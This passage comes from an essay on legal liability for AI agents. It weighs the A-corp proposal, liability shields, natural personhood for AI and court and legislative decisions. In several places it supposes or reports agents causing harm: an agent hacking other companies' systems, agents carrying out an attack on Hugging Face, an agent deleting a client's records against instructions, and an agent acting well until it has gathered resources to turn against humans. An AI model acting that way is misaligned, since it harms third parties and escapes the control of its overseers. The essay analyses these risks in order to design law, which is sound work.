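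This may be too optimistic. The owner can take money out of the company, so the manager may not be able to keep the assets it is guarding. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that an owner who disagreed with the manager's goals might pay out everything as dividends and close the company. It suggests that owners might instead offer their agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on goals of their own. An accounting firm that only wants its ledgers tidied may see little reason to pay such a salary.

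Competition might also favour companies that are good at hiding the harm they cause, since they would avoid paying damages too. Certificates make harm harder to hide, but only when the act that caused it carries one, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is unlikely to attach a certificate.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib recognise that some agents will lie about who they are, and that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car could not have checked the AI's certificate beforehand. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check the certificates of agents they deal with. An unregistered agent would then find it hard to buy computing time. That restriction would have made little difference to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was already supplying the computing time.

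### Would it be enough to make the owner pay?

The law could instead hold only humans and ordinary companies liable for what AI agents do, but *How to Count AIs* argues that this would leave some harms undeterred. It gives the example of a Walmart employee who commits a murder when the law can hold only Walmart liable. Walmart's managers could not have predicted the murder or watched every employee all day, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it. Similarly, checking each of an AI agent's decisions could cost its owner more than the agent saves.

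The comparison makes a good case for sanctioning an agent that knows it is about to cause harm and has something of its own to lose. The threat of prison gives a murderer a reason not to kill even if he cares nothing about Walmart. But there is still little evidence that AI agents respond to penalties on themselves. In the experiment with the purchasing assistants, some models did take account of a fine that the company they worked for would have to pay. If an agent already tries to protect its owner from fines, making the owner liable may be enough to deter it. An A-corp would add the most deterrence if an agent cared about its own resources but not its owner's.

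Making owners pay even when they have been careful could also prevent harm, because an owner who cannot predict what an agent will do can still choose a safer agent or keep it away from risky work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think liability does not deter people from harms they had no practical way of preventing. This is true once the agent is at work, but the firm could have chosen not to give it the ledger.

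The paper replies to three broader objections. The first is that it treats software as if it had desires and fears. The paper answers that it means only that agents act in ways that tend to bring about certain results, so a change in costs can alter what they do. That is a reasonable answer about deterrence, but it does not show that any particular agent will respond to a fine.

Another objection is that an agent might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to turn against humans, and that an A-corp would help it gather them. The paper argues that agents would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for those resources to be held where courts can see and confiscate them. Agents that can get rich legally also have less to gain from breaking the law, and other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that threatened their trade. This argument depends on courts still being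 able to enforce a judgment against a very rich A-corp, which someone worried about powerful AI would doubt.

Finally, A-corps might come to control much of the economy and leave humans with little power. The authors point out that without A-corps, the profits of automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and voters could ban them from sensitive industries. But rich A-corps might try to influence how governments tax and regulate them, as rich companies already do.

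### Liability shields

The best-known argument against legal personhood for AI is that personhood would protect the humans who profit from the AI. Chesterman makes this point, drawing on a 2017 paper by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell the victim of a crash to sue the car. The victim might win and still receive nothing if the car owned nothing.

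An A-corp must have assets, so it partly avoids this problem. But its owner's liability is limited. Suppose, for example, that the firm puts $10,000 into an A-corp, and the bakery signs its contract with the A-corp. Each year, the agent has a 5% chance of wrongly deleting records worth $50,000 to the bakery. A backup service that costs $1,000 a year would prevent the loss.

If the firm had to pay for the whole loss, it would expect to pay 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500 a year without backups, so it would buy them. With the A-corp, it can lose only its $10,000, so its expected loss is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 a year, less than the backups cost. If the deletion happens, the bakery bears at least $40,000 of the loss.

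The agent that manages the company might make the same decision, since it also has no more than $10,000 to protect. It might decide differently if it cared about the company's future earnings. On these figures, it would buy the backups if keeping the company alive were worth more than $20,000 to it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that limited liability still leaves owners liable in some cases, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. Courts can already make owners pay personally if a company has too little money for the risks it takes, or exists to cover up a fraud. Owners also remain liable for harm they order. This is a fair reply, but the bakery would have to persuade a court that $10,000 was too little, which could take a long and expensive lawsuit. A law that required insurance from the start would help the bakery more.

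Chesterman thinks states could make AI systems legal persons but for now should not. He argues that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to humans, whereas an AI system may act in ways that even its makers cannot explain. He would rather strengthen the duties of the people involved by requiring them to track what their systems do, supervise those systems closely and set money aside for possible harms. He does not rule out special companies for AI systems, provided any limit on liability is open and subject to the usual rules. His practical advice is therefore closer to the A-corp than his opposition to AI personhood suggests. The main remaining difference is whether the company should exist partly to influence the AI itself.

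Agents can also be made traceable without becoming legal persons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering them as legal objects, each tied to at least one person or company that answers for it. Registration would work much like a car's number plate, which helps the police find the driver without making the car a legal person.

### Persons by nature

Alexander and colleagues discuss a much larger change. They distinguish fictional legal persons, such as corporations, from natural ones, such as human beings, and think some future AI systems might be natural persons if they were advanced enough and clearly distinct from one another. The law creates corporations and can dissolve them, but it merely recognises human beings, who exist whether or not anyone has registered their births and whose basic rights rest on what they are.

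Their main concern is whether the law would remain coherent. They think courts can probably go on treating today's systems as objects, even in difficult cases about harm and copyright. But people may one day want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and nobody can do any of those things with an object. Countries might also disagree, so that a robot was a person in one and property in another.

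A corporation would be a poor solution to that kind of problem. If someone left her house to a company set up for her robot, the company's owner could sell the house and close the company. The robot would have no say, because the company would be the legal person. If the robot did have interests that mattered in their own right, this would be like protecting a child by setting up a company in her name and letting a stranger own it.

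The proposal doesn't help much with the bookkeeping agent, which is not clearly distinct from the other instances of its model. Recognising an agent as a natural person could also make the agent harder to correct. Natural persons ordinarily have rights to life and to freedom from slavery, and a firm could hardly keep wiping the memory of an agent that had those rights. Since it is so uncertain whether any AI has interests of its own, a legislature that only wants to compensate businesses such as bakeries has no reason to recognise agents as natural persons.

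### What courts and legislatures have decided

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could apply for the reduction after his trip. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in 2024. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently given him false information, and that he had lost money by relying on it.

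Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal, quoted in Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. A static page remembers nothing, so on this reasoning the chatbot's memory could not have mattered either. But the airline seems to have offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and small-claims decisions carry little weight as precedents.

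Courts sometimes describe the provider of an AI system, rather than the system itself, as an agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. Dentons, a law firm, noted at the time that the Commission could refuse the request as long as it gave reasons. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

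The EU instead revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Manufacturers of defective products, which now include software, have to compensate people for certain kinds of harm even if they were not negligent. Under Article 7(2), courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning or acquire new features after it reaches the market. Of these laws, this one comes closest to giving weight to what an agent remembers, but it treats learning as a feature of a product, and the manufacturer may have to pay. If the bookkeeping agent had learned from the florist's job to ignore instructions, a court could count that against its manufacturer. The bakery's owner would still get nothing under the directive, because it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

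California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The accounting firm therefore could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a word of thanks from the bookkeeper to lead to the deletion. The agent's memory might then matter a good deal as evidence of what the firm could have known.

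Some American states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Neither law makes an exception for systems that remember what they have done. A court might still allow an A-corp in these states, since the legal person would be the company, not the AI agents running it.

The Hugging Face attack has also led to a lawsuit. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state can argue that the company should have stopped the agents without working out how many took part or which of them remember the attack.
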